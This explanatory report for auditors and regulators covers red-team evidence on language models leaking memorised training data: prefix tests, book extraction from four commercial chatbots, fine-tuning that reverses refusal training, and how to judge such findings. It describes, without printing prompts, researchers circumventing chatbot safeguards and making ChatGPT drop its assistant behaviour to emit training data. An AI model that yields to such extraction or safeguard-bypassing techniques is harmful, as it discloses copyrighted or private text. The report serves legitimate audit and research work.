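# Red-Teaming Language Models for Auditors and Regulators: Memorised Data, Regulated Content and Logs

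## What red teams test and what auditors and regulators need

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail, as an adversary or a careless user might. Developers do it before they release a model, and outside researchers do it afterwards, often without the developer's help.

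Engineers read red-team results to find out what to repair, while auditors, regulators and courts use them to decide whether a company broke a rule or a promise, a decision they must then defend. Three kinds of finding matter to them. The first is that a model leaks its training data, meaning that its outputs disclose something about the text its developer trained it on. The second is that a model produces regulated content, which is output whose production the law forbids, restricts or reserves to licensed people. The third is that the operator lacks records, especially logs, which are automatic records of what a system received, did and returned, with the time and the version.

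Leaked training data needs the most explanation, since it is not obvious how a program that predicts words comes to contain anybody's text.

### How text ends up in a model

Before training, software splits the text into tokens, the units a model reads and writes. A token averages about three quarters of an English word. The model consists of numbers, called weights, that set how strongly each part of a large network of simple calculations influences the next. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives the example of a model trained on enough fairy tales to rank "time" as the most likely token after "once upon a". To write, the program picks one of the possible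 tokens, adds it to the text so far and runs the network again.

The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training pushes this product up for every document in the training set. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the perfect solution would be to memorise everything, so that every opening led to its exact continuation. Real models fall far short of that because the data is so vast, but some individual passages do end up in the weights nearly whole. Average error can hide these passages. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, it was only about 10% smaller on training text than on unseen text. Many people found such small gaps reassuring, because they expected a model that had memorised its data to do much better on that data than on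 new text.

A model can learn from a text without memorising it. Cooper and Grimmelmann illustrate the difference with two pictures from image generators. One is a grainy but unmistakable copy of a training photograph, which researchers obtained by entering the name of the woman it shows. The other shows Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford. The character is recognisable, but no such picture existed for the system to copy.

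### Memorisation, extraction and regurgitation

Cooper and Grimmelmann define memorisation as having occurred when it is possible to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of a specific piece of training data. Memorisation happens during training and is a property of the model, while regurgitation and extraction are properties of its outputs. Regurgitation is any output that reproduces training text, whether or not the user sought it. Extraction is regurgitation that the user set out to produce. Both require memorisation, but a model can memorise a passage without anyone ever seeing it in an output.

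When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it exhibited outputs from GPT-4 that matched its articles for hundreds of words. OpenAI answered that the newspaper had misused the product and that ordinary users do not behave this way. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the complaint by comparing it to suing a toothpick company because anyone who measures a toothpick in exactly the right way can decode that day's *Times* from its length. The comparison fails because the instructions for reading the toothpick would have to contain the article, whereas the model returned paragraphs that nobody had typed in. OpenAI's answer is better and may be true, but it concerns how often regurgitation happens and does not refute the claim that the model memorised the articles.

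Matching paragraphs alone do not prove that the model memorised an article. The product may have fetched the article from the web when it was asked the question (retrieval), or the model may have guessed well. Testers rule out guessing by running the same test on similar text the model never saw (a matched comparison). Leakage can also occur without copying, because the mere fact that someone's record was in the training data can be sensitive. Membership inference is a technique for guessing this from a model's behaviour.

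### The fifty-token test

Most measurements of memorisation come from one simple procedure, the prefix test.

1. The tester takes a passage of 100 tokens from text known to be in the training data.
2. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens and nothing else.
3. The model writes the next 50. In the usual setting it always picks the most probable token, so that a second run gives the same answer.
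4. The tester compares those 50 tokens with the original. Only a word-for-word match counts.
5. After thousands of passages, the tester reports the share that matched.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, call this the standard metric in research and in the reports developers publish with new models. They ran it on OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, using 5,000 passages from Wikipedia. The model reproduced 37 of them (0.74%), and almost none from articles written after its training ended.

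Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, chose fifty tokens because they wanted a length at which two texts could not match by accident. They looked for overlaps between the training data and news articles that journalists wrote later, found none longer than 25 tokens apart from direct quotations, and doubled that figure to be safe. Fifty tokens is still only perhaps two sentences.

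The test errs towards missing memorised text. It doesn't count a copy with one word changed, a paraphrase, or a passage that the model would return only after a different prompt. A match can therefore be strong evidence that the passage is in the model, but a failure is no evidence that it is absent.

### What makes memorisation likelier

Repetition in the training data is the clearest cause of memorisation. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, tested the GPT-Neo models, the largest of which had 6 billion weights. They found that the share of passages a model could reproduce rose with the logarithm of the number of times a passage occurred in the training data. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, found the same trend in newer models. Comma, an open model with 7 billion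 weights, returned the true continuation in 0.9% of attempts when the passage occurred once in its training data and in 48.5% when it occurred ten times or more, though the second figure rests on only 26 passages. The effect also depends on the model and the data. For OLMo 3 32B, the rate rose only from 0.2% to 2.8%.

Larger models also reproduce more of their training data. In the 2022 study, a tenfold increase in the number of weights added 19 percentage points to the share of passages reproduced. To check whether larger models were just better at guessing, Carlini and colleagues gave the same passages to GPT-2, which had been trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. These figures show a trend, but they come from small, older models and a sample deliberately weighted towards heavily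 repeated passages. The same study's estimate that the largest GPT-Neo had memorised at least 1% of its training data is a more useful guide to how much a model memorises overall.

A longer prompt can show a tester more of what a model has memorised, though it leaves the model's weights unchanged. The largest GPT-Neo model reproduced 33% of the passages in that sample when prompted with 50 tokens and 65% when prompted with 450. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with prompts of 25 to 800 tokens and found that longer prompts reveal more only up to a point. For some books, the model reproduced almost nothing at any prompt length. Carlini and colleagues concluded from the GPT-Neo result that a proper audit probably has to prompt the model with its training data, which outsiders seldom have.

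Developers can influence how much a model memorises. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open model of that name, describes a test in which the model's own developers found no word-for-word memorisation, even of text that appeared up to 128 times in training. They credit a training method that skips selected tokens, so that the model never learns an unbroken passage. If the result holds up elsewhere, companies will find it hard to present memorisation as an unavoidable side effect of training.

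Barmina and colleagues measured how often ordinary users run into memorised text, which regulators cannot learn from the figures above. They checked every output of three open models against the full training data and counted those that contained at least 50 tokens of it word for word. When the prompt was the true opening of a training document, 9.0% to 13.6% of outputs contained such a passage. The share was 0.4% to 0.9% for everyday sentences and 1.4% to 2.8% for sentences close in subject to the training data. With no prompt, it was 1.9% to 41.4%, though most of that text was licences, computer code and templates. Because the rate depends on the prompt, a company can correctly quote the everyday figure while a claimant correctly quotes the much higher one for true openings of the same model's training documents.

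### Two early extractions

In the GPT-2 study, presented at a security conference in 2021, Carlini and colleagues picked out 1,800 outputs that looked like memorised text. With help from GPT-2's creators, they confirmed that more than 600 were exact copies from the training data. One contained a private individual's name, address, email, telephone and fax numbers. Two years later, Nasr and colleagues tested ChatGPT, which at first seemed to have memorised almost nothing. They then found a way to make it stop behaving like a chat assistant, and recovered over 10,000 passages of training data for about $200 in fees. They told OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. Both models are long out of date, but the ChatGPT result is still relevant to auditors because it showed that the training that made the model a polite assistant had hidden the memorised text without removing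 it.

### Looking for failures and checking against criteria

A red team succeeds when it finds a failure. If it finds none, the system may be sound, or the team may have been unlucky, short of time or not very good. By contrast, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Within an audit, it distinguishes evaluation, which measures something, from verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true.

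Red-team results need a criterion before anyone can judge them a pass or a fail. Barmina and colleagues state that their measure is not an audit instrument, that its scores correspond to no threshold in data-protection law, copyright law or the European Union's AI Act, and that a low score does not show any given document to be safe. A regulator who learns that a model reproduces 1% of sampled passages does not yet know whether the company did anything wrong. The criterion has to come from a statute (European law, for instance, contains duties to test and to keep logs), a contract, or the company's own published promises.

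### What each level of access can establish

How much a tester can conclude also depends on what the company lets them see. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) sort access into types, and three of them matter most here.

A tester with black-box access can only type prompts and read outputs, as any customer can. This is enough to establish that a certain product returned a certain text on a certain day. If the product does not return a text, the tester cannot tell whether the model lacks it or a filter blocked it, because nobody can study the filter separately from outside. The tester also usually cannot check whether a text was in the training data. Nasr and colleagues had to assemble nine terabytes of public web text as a stand-in for ChatGPT's training data, so they could not count any training data that the stand-in lacked.

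White-box access, meaning access to the weights, lets a tester run the model without the product's filters, calculate the exact probability of a passage instead of waiting for it to appear, and train the model a little further to see what its safety training conceals. Further training is important when testing for regulated content, because it can remove safeguards. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safeguards. However, the weights do not include a list of the texts used to train the model.

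To confirm that a passage was in the training data and count how often it appeared, a tester needs the data itself. Establishing what the company knew requires documents such as internal test results. Casper and colleagues call this outside-the-box access, and Brundage and colleagues also list system logs, incident reports, board minutes and staff interviews. Few outsiders get such access, and Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments still rely on public information and publicly accessible products. The best-documented findings therefore concern open research models rather than the systems most people use, which outsiders can examine least.

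### The parts of a checkable finding

Scientific papers on extraction now appear regularly in lawsuits, and Cooper and colleagues complain that the people who cite them do not always ask whether the evidence supports the claim. Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret an audit result without knowing the auditor's access and methods. The table lists the seven things needed by a reader who did not take part in the test, using the prefix test that Barmina and colleagues ran on OLMo 3 32B as the example.

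| Part of the finding | Why an outsider needs it | OLMo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and date | A result holds for one version, and companies keep changing their products | Olmo-3-1125-32B, before any chat training |
| Exact procedure | Other prompts or settings give other results | First 50 tokens of 1,000 training documents; up to 256 new tokens, with some randomness in the choice of each |
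| Number of attempts | More attempts produce more matches | 10 per prompt |
| Comparison case | It separates memory from good guessing | No matched unseen text; the researchers compared true openings with ordinary prompts |
| Result | The reader needs the margin of error too | True continuation in 1.28% of outputs (95% interval 0.67% to 1.98%) |
| Cost | It shows who else could do the same | 60,000 to 70,000 processor hours just to make the training data searchable |
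| What the testers left out | Readers tend to assume that a test covered everything | Chat versions, real users' prompts, paraphrases |

The number of attempts is easy to leave out of a report, but it can change what a result means. If a model has probability p of producing a passage on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a passage with one chance in a thousand, that comes to 63% after 1,000 attempts and 95% after 3,000. "The model reproduced the article" could therefore describe something that happens to every user who asks, or something that happens only after thousands of automated attempts. In the OLMo 3 test, 1.28% of single outputs matched, but 1.8% of prompts produced a match at least once in their ten attempts, so a report needs to state which of these rates it gives.

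The date of a test matters more for a hosted chatbot than for OLMo 3. Anyone can download the OLMo weights and repeat the test, but a company may have replaced its chatbot by the time a regulator reads the finding. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want every finding to state the conditions under which it remains valid.

The same seven parts apply to regulated content, though their relative importance changes. If a law forbids an output altogether, one well-documented instance may be enough, but if it requires reasonable precautions, a single instance is weak evidence without the number of attempts made to produce it. Missing records fit the scheme least well. Prompting a model can't reveal a gap in a company's logs, so the tester has to request documents, and the procedure becomes a list of what the tester asked for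 and what the company handed over. A company can also hand over records that look complete but aren't. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem and treat it as the central difficulty at high levels of assurance. They propose four levels and consider the upper two not yet feasible.

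## Whole books extracted from four commercial chatbots

Fifty tokens is about two sentences, but a publisher who suspects copying wants to know whether a model can reproduce the whole book. Commercial chatbots are hard to test for this, because their developers train them to refuse requests for copyrighted text and add filters that check the output. In two American copyright cases decided in 2025, the judges said the plaintiffs had brought no compelling evidence that the companies' models could reproduce the authors' books. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an ordinary paying customer, with no access to a model's weights, could get such evidence.

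### The books and the procedure

The researchers tested four commercial models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google and Grok 3 from xAI. The experiments ran from mid-August to mid-September 2025 and covered eleven books still in copyright in the United States, plus *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, which are not. An earlier study had found that another model had heavily memorised most of these thirteen books, so the list leans towards famous titles and does not represent books in general. As a control, the researchers added a novel published on 31 July 2025, long after the training data of all four models ended.

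Each run began with a probe in which the researchers gave the model the opening of a book, usually a sentence or two with the end cut off, and asked it to continue word for word. They went on only if the reply reproduced at least 60% of the withheld part in one unbroken run of words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 complied only after the researchers had circumvented their safeguards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied straight away. The researchers then kept asking for more, without supplying any further text from the book, until the model returned a refusal or an end-of-book message, or the run reached a limit on the number of requests. A few runs stopped earlier because of server errors.

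The probe failed on the control novel for all four models, as expected. It also failed for all four on *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel by Courtney Milan, even though the book is in Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers are known to have used for training.

### Counting only long passages

A model that writes out 80,000 words will drop some commas and skip some sentences, so the prefix test, which requires an exact match, doesn't work for a whole book. Ahmed and colleagues replaced it with a score called near-verbatim recall, the share of the book's words that appear in the output in long, nearly exact passages and in the right order.

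Suppose a story is 1,000 words long. The output contains 60 words of it exactly, then one changed word, then another 90 exact words. Several pages later it contains another 40 exact words, and a dozen short phrases from the story are scattered through the rest. The scoring program first joins matching stretches separated by no more than two words, which turns the 60 and the 90 into one passage of 150, and discards anything shorter than 20 words, which removes the scattered phrases. It then joins what remains across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything shorter than 100 words, which removes the 40-word stretch. Only the 150-word passage remains. The changed word isn't counted, so near-verbatim recall is 150 out of 1,000, or 15%.

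The 100-word minimum excludes coincidental matches. Stock phrases and names often match by accident, and a model that has picked up only the plot and manner of a famous novel will produce many short overlaps with it. Text rarely matches 100 consecutive words of a particular novel by luck (the next section covers what else a valid claim requires). The researchers knowingly accepted that the score misses some real copying, such as passages that appear out of order or in fragments, so their percentages are best read as lower bounds.

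The score also does not count imitation. When asked to continue *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote a scene with the book's characters facing its monsters in the same forest, but in sentences that do not occur in the book. Ahmed and colleagues saw thousands of words of this kind from all four models. They note that copyright law is not limited to near-exact copying, but they did not try to measure this kind of imitation.

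### What came out

The researchers give the most detail for the first Harry Potter book, which is about 82,000 words long.

| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-verbatim recall | 95.8% | 76.8% | 70.3% | 4.0% |
| Attempts before the model continued the opening | 258 | 1 | 1 | 5,179 |
| Requests to continue | 480 | 171 | 52 | 31 |
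| Cost of those requests | $119.97 | $2.44 | $8.16 | $1.37 |
| Longest single passage, in words | 6,658 | 9,070 | 6,337 | 821 |

A table in the paper's appendix gives slightly lower recall for the same book, at 92.3%, 74.0%, 69.0% and 3.9%. The difference doesn't change the findings in any important way, but a lawyer who quotes 95.8% can expect the other side to have found the 92.3% figure.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also returned nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and of the two out-of-copyright books. It gave about 70% of *The Hobbit* and about a third each of *The Hunger Games* and the fourth Harry Potter book. Even the best output, the *Great Gatsby* run at 97.5%, was not a clean copy, because it included long stretches of the novel more than once.

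Most runs recovered far less. Of the 45 that got past the probe and produced a score, 34 recovered 10% of the book or less. Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded 10% only on the first Harry Potter book, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered 2% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* and 0.1% of *Catch-22*. The high percentages came from a handful of extremely famous books, probably because copies and quotations of them are repeated across the web, but nobody outside the companies can count the copies.

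A small percentage of a long book can still be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* extracted from Grok 3 comes to roughly 3,700 words, which is longer than many short stories.

GPT-4.1's low score in the table, 4.0%, mostly reflects where the model refused to continue. All of the extracted text, about 3,200 words, came from the first chapter, and the refusal came at the end of that chapter. The researchers then recovered more of the memorised text with a more persistent procedure, which started afresh at each chapter and repeated refused requests. This procedure also gave the model more of the book to start from, so the two sets of results are not strictly comparable. Grok 3's run on *1984* also ended with a refusal, at the 24th request, after a stretch of exact text.

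### Why the results do not rank the models

Ahmed and colleagues say repeatedly that their experiments do not show that Anthropic's model had memorised the most and OpenAI's the least, though the table may suggest it. They tuned each model's settings separately, including the length of its replies and, where the company allowed it, a penalty for repeating words, and kept the settings that extracted the most text. They circumvented safeguards on only two models, although doing so might have changed the results for the others too. The table also shows only one run per model. When they tried nine combinations of settings on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the amount recovered from the same book varied widely. Ranking the models would require many more runs under matched conditions.

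The $2.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro covers only the reported run, made once the researchers knew which settings to use. All their Gemini runs on that book, including the search for those settings, cost $171.26. Spending more did not guarantee a result: the most expensive Claude run cost $189.20 and yielded 2% of *Beloved*. Ahmed and colleagues accept that this is a poor way to pirate a novel, but a few hundred dollars is very little for an investigator, and much of the work needs no special equipment.

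The researchers ran the main experiments through the companies' programming interfaces, which software developers use, rather than the chat websites. In an early trial, the ChatGPT website produced the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby*, which the researchers could not reliably get from the programming interface. They suspect that their figures understate how much text the consumer product would output. An auditor who tests only one way into a system can therefore misjudge what another would produce, even when the same company runs both.

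### Ninety days' notice

Before publishing, the researchers followed responsible disclosure, a custom from computer security in which whoever finds a flaw tells the company privately and gives it a fixed time to act. They wrote to all four companies on 9 September 2025 and promised to wait 90 days. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the message. By 29 November, Anthropic no longer offered the Claude 3.7 Sonnet series in its chat interface, but companies routinely retire old models and the researchers do not link the withdrawal to their letter. When the period ended on 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems, though the researchers do not say which. The paper came out in January 2026. It includes full side-by-side comparisons only for *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, to avoid distributing books in copyright.

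The custom suits ordinary software better than memorised text. A programmer can usually close a security hole within 90 days. A company can add a filter or a refusal in that time, but the text stays in the weights unless the company changes the model itself. Disclosure also gives regulators a definite date. The companies had written notice from 9 September 2025 that outsiders could extract long passages, so a regulator can ask what each company did next.

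The companies have since replaced all four models, and no published book-extraction test seems to cover a model released in 2026. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) extended the testing to 81 books by 47 contemporary authors, but it too used older models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1). It reports that a little extra training in expanding plot summaries into full text led the models to reproduce passages word for word from books left out of that training. Whether current chatbots would resist extraction better is unknown. Their developers have had a year's warning, but larger models tend to memorise more.

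### The earlier result on open models

Ahmed and colleagues chose most of their books from the results of *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, which examined 50 books in 17 models whose weights anyone can download. Those researchers moved a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time and used the weights to calculate the probability that the model, given the first half of the window, would produce the second half exactly. They counted a passage if the probability was at least 0.1%, or one in a thousand. This threshold is stricter than it may seem, because reaching it over 50 tokens requires an average probability of about 87% for each correct token. Most models had not memorised most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few in full, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter. Given just the first few tokens of chapter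 one, it could be made to write out nearly the whole Harry Potter book, with the same result every time. The researchers argue that this pattern suits neither side in court, because it undercuts the companies' claim that a model holds only statistical correlations but also makes class actions harder, since one author's book may be almost entirely in the model while another's is barely there.

### How often models leak when nobody is trying

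In all the experiments so far in this section, researchers tried to make a model reproduce a book. The results show what a model can do, but not what it tends to do in normal use. Barmina and colleagues call these capability and propensity, and built a test that measures both on the same model.

The researchers prompted the models with true openings, everyday sentences, sentences close in subject to the training data, or a single common word such as "The", and also ran them with no prompt. They removed any everyday sentence that appeared word for word in the training data. For OLMo 3 32B, this removed 826 of 2,000 English sentences, which suggests how much text such a model has seen. They collected 10,000 outputs per setting for each pairing of a model with a body of training text, 200,000 in all. The models were OLMo 3, Comma, and a version of Comma that other developers had trained further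 on a mixture of mostly Danish text.

To relate the two kinds of result, they compute a propensity score:

propensity score = p / (p + c)

Here p is the rate of copying when nobody tries to provoke it, and c is the rate when the tester supplies true openings. A score of 0 means that no copying appeared without provocation, and 0.5 means that the two rates were equal. For OLMo 3, 0.8% of outputs prompted by everyday sentences contained a training passage of at least 50 tokens, against 9.0% of those prompted by true openings, so the score is about 0.08. With no prompt at all, the rate was 41.4% and the score 0.82. Because the score is a ratio, it doesn't show how much a model copies. A model that copies in 0.1% of outputs in both settings scores 0.5, and so does one that copies in 40%. Barmina and colleagues therefore insist on printing both rates beside the score.

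The rates rise with repeated attempts. When the models produced ten outputs for each sentence, at least one output contained a long training passage for 3.3% to 7.2% of the everyday sentences and 10.7% to 16.2% of the sentences close in subject to the training data. Everyday sentences led the models to produce Bible verses and reading-comprehension exercises, and an academic sentence might lead to the licence notice of an open-access journal. Little of this would concern a rights holder, but some of the unprompted text was not boilerplate. When only passages whose opening appears once in the training data are counted, 6.6% of Comma's unprompted outputs still contained such a passage, slightly more than the 5.1% of its outputs from true openings.

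When the models received the true opening of a document, they returned its real continuation in only 1.0% to 2.2% of outputs. Most of the long passages they copied came from documents the tester had not asked about. An audit that checks only for the expected continuation will miss these passages.

The study omits the two cases regulators would most like to know about, chat models and requests that name a book or an author without quoting. Most people would presumably ask in the second way. For chat products, Barmina and colleagues cite Aerni and colleagues, who earlier found that up to 15% of the text chatbots wrote in response to harmless requests overlapped with a large snapshot of the web. That count included matches as short as 50 characters, perhaps nine words, which could easily be coincidental. Measuring the true rate in a commercial product requires the company's own records of conversations,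 which are at issue in the *New York Times* lawsuit.

Real products also surround a user's question with other text, such as instructions and documents fetched from a database. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects how likely a model is to reproduce memorised passages. For 50,000 passages of web text and three small chat models, they calculated the probability of the true continuation when the opening stood alone, followed a related document or followed an unrelated one. They counted a passage as extractable if this probability was above a threshold of roughly one in nine million. Adding a document suppressed memorised passages more often than it released them, which agrees with earlier findings that retrieval reduces leakage. However, many passages stayed extractable whatever came before them, and some became extractable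 only when a document was added, so a test using openings alone would have missed those. Almost all the changes involved passages near the threshold. Because the threshold was so low, the results show how added text changes a model's probability of reproducing memorised passages, not what a customer is likely to see.

### Reporting the worst case and the ordinary case

A copyright owner who argues that the model contains a copy of a book needs the worst-case extraction result, because one long, faithful passage is good evidence of a copy however much work it took to get. To argue lost sales, the owner needs evidence of what the chatbot produces in ordinary use, because readers don't stop buying a novel when a research team extracts it for $120.

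The gap between what a chatbot has memorised and what it leaks in daily use matters to an auditor. In a commercial product, refusals and filters can account for much of that gap, and they are less dependable than the model's weights. GPT-4.1 sometimes granted a request it had just refused, and the ChatGPT website released chapters that the programming interface withheld. If two chatbots leak almost nothing in daily use but only one has memorised whole books, a faulty update to the filters is a serious matter only for that one. An auditor who saw only the figures for daily use could not tell which one it was.

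The number of passages copied in everyday use depends on the number of users as well as the rate. The lowest rate for everyday sentences in Barmina and colleagues' study was 0.4%. If a service handled a million requests a day and copied a long passage at that rate, it would produce 4,000 such passages daily without anyone attacking it.

A "worst case" is also only the worst result that a particular method found. OLMo 3 copied more often with no prompt than under the standard attack, so the attack figure was not an upper limit. A method can also register text that nobody could obtain in practice. Cooper and colleagues propose calling memorised text extractable only if the model will almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of attempts, and one chance in nine million falls far short of that. A report that gives a worst case should therefore also state how thoroughly the testers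 looked for a worse one.

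## When a matching passage proves memorisation

The study that extracted books from four chatbots counted only matches of at least 100 words. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (March 2026) counted matches as short as five words and reported that models could reproduce up to 85 to 90% of some copyrighted books. In September, Cooper (2026) argued in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that the method behind this figure was invalid. Cooper had a competing measure to defend, having co-written the chatbot study, but readers can check most of the criticism against *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* and its published code.

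Cooper went public because people bringing or considering copyright lawsuits hoped to cite the paper as evidence. In one of the 2025 rulings, the judge wrote that the authors suing Meta had presented no evidence that its models' outputs would dilute the market for their books. *On Memorization* (2026), by the non-profit group Authors Alliance, describes *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* as part of an effort to supply such evidence.

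### What the fine-tuned models wrote

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. OpenAI and Google sell it as a service. The researchers wanted to know whether it would undo the training that stops chatbots from reciting books. They cut books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, summarise each one in about half as many words, keeping the sentences in their original order. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand such summaries into the original text. They tested the models on summaries of books left out of the fine-tuning, and collected 100 outputs for each excerpt.

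Unlike earlier extraction tests, which supplied some real text from the book, this one supplied only a description. The task resembles what commercial writing assistants do, so the researchers warn that a customer who only wants to imitate an author's style could end up copying the author's sentences.

The longest exact passage in a single output was more than 460 words. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote out over 400 words of a Joan Didion essay on self-respect, and GPT-4o produced 225 consecutive words of Kazuo Ishiguro's *Never Let Me Go*. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words from any of the 81 test books.

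For 30 of the books, the researchers had fine-tuned the models on other works by the same author, so the models might only have learned the author's style. For the other 51, they fine-tuned only on books by Haruki Murakami, and the models still reproduced long passages by other writers. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well, while fine-tuning on synthetic stories worked much less well. The researchers conclude that the models had memorised the books in their original training and that fine-tuning on real books made the text accessible again. They call this "compelling evidence that model weights store copies of copyrighted works", and argue that it weakens court rulings that favoured AI companies partly because the companies' safeguards seemed to work.

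They also tried to find out where the text in the models' training data came from. They searched for the 50 longest passages from each book in two public collections of web pages, each of about four trillion tokens. Roughly 90% of the passages longer than 150 words were missing when case and punctuation had to match exactly, but only about 13% were missing when the search ignored both. Most of this text is therefore on the web in some form, so the search only weakly supports the researchers' view that the models trained on complete pirated copies. Two well-known pirated collections together contain 80 of the 81 books, but they probably contain most popular books.

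### How five-word matches add up to most of a book

The figure of 85 to 90% is a coverage score, which *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* defines as the fraction of a book's words that fall inside at least one match. A program compares every output with the entire book and marks each run of five or more consecutive words that they share. It then unmarks any five-word run that also appears in the prompt. A book of 300 excerpts yields 30,000 outputs, about a hundred times as much text as the book itself, and a word counts as covered if just one of those outputs matched it. The figure therefore does not mean that a model wrote out most of a book.

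A high score can therefore describe very different results, as three rows from the paper's tables show.

| Book and model | Coverage | Longest exact passage in one output | Passages over 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Never Let Me Go*, GPT-4o after fine-tuning | 60.8% | 225 words | 117 |
| *Normal People*, DeepSeek-V3.1 after fine-tuning | 38.9% | 18 words | 0 |
| *Conversations with Friends*, GPT-4o before fine-tuning | 12.4% | 13 words | 0 |

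GPT-4o had clearly memorised parts of Ishiguro's novel. The second row is weaker evidence than its coverage suggests, because the model never wrote more than 18 consecutive words of *Normal People*. Cooper counted 24 such cases among the 243 combinations of book and model, with coverage between 20% and 51% but no passage longer than 20 words.

Short matches are weak evidence of memorisation because a good model can guess them. Suppose a model was not trained on a book, but the plot and grammar leave so few options that it has an even chance of guessing each next word correctly. It has a one in 32 chance of matching a particular run of five words, and a 96% chance of matching it at least once in 100 attempts. For a run of 37 words, the chance over 100 attempts is less than one in a billion. Real words are not all equally easy to guess, but the chance of a match falls just as steeply with length.

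Thirty-seven words is roughly 50 tokens, the minimum match length that Nasr and colleagues had chosen. That minimum became the usual one because researchers in this field consider a false claim of memorisation worse than a missed one, and requiring long matches keeps false claims rare without the tester having to measure the error rate. It is only a rule of thumb, though. Cooper accepts that many short matches could in principle support a valid claim together, provided the tester measures how often they occur by chance.

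### When the prompt supplies the text

Even a long match doesn't prove memorisation if the prompt contains the passage. If a tester gives a chatbot the first sentence of a Harry Potter book and asks it to repeat the sentence, it will do so whether or not it has memorised the book. Cooper and colleagues showed this with the chat version of OLMo 2 32B. They asked it to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 that were not in it, and it succeeded equally often with both. A tester who had tried only the training passages could have reported a very high extraction rate.

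The same mistake can occur in a serious experiment. One published method is to search for a prompt that makes the model produce a chosen sentence, and to count the sentence as memorised if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. This works on the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing all the shots you don't take. Cooper and colleagues got it to work equally well on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA finals, years after the model, Llama 2 13B, was trained. The model may well have memorised Gretzky's line, but this method cannot show that it did.

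Cooper suspects that the summaries in the prompts of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* leaked the text in a subtler way. They named the characters, kept the events in order and sometimes reused the book's own phrases. Cooper gives the example of a novel containing the words "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" and a summary in which Frodo, with his companion Sam, decides one night to go down to the marsh. A capable model could reconstruct the original sentence from that summary without ever having seen the novel. The program would still count the match, because it removes only unbroken five-word runs that appear in the prompt, and the summary shares no run that long with the sentence. The published code also contains an instruction, not mentioned in the paper, for GPT-4o to use every sentence of the summary in order and leave out no detail.

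### The missing control

The researchers could have measured both effects with a negative control, by running the whole procedure, including the summaries, on novels published after the models' training ended. Any coverage those novels scored would have been a false positive, because the models cannot have seen them.

Their control with synthetic stories does not fill this gap, because it changed the fine-tuning material and kept the same test books. Its results also cast doubt on the score. GPT-4o covered 6.3% of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* before any fine-tuning and 19.4% after fine-tuning on synthetic stories, but its longest exact passage stayed at 18 words. The researchers call this "near-zero extraction", which is reasonable judging by the longest passage. But as Cooper points out, a score of 19.4% cannot be treated as almost nothing in the control if it would count as a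 fifth of a book in the main experiment.

The researchers do not seem to have published a direct reply. A later version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* does not cite Cooper's criticism, but it breaks coverage down by match length and adds two checks that are relevant to the dispute.

In one check, the researchers scored 30 of the test books against outputs the models had written for unrelated books. Coverage averaged 11.1%, compared with 35.2% for outputs written for the right book. Accidental matches could account for nearly a third of the average score on those books. This check cannot detect leakage, because the prompts for those outputs described different books.

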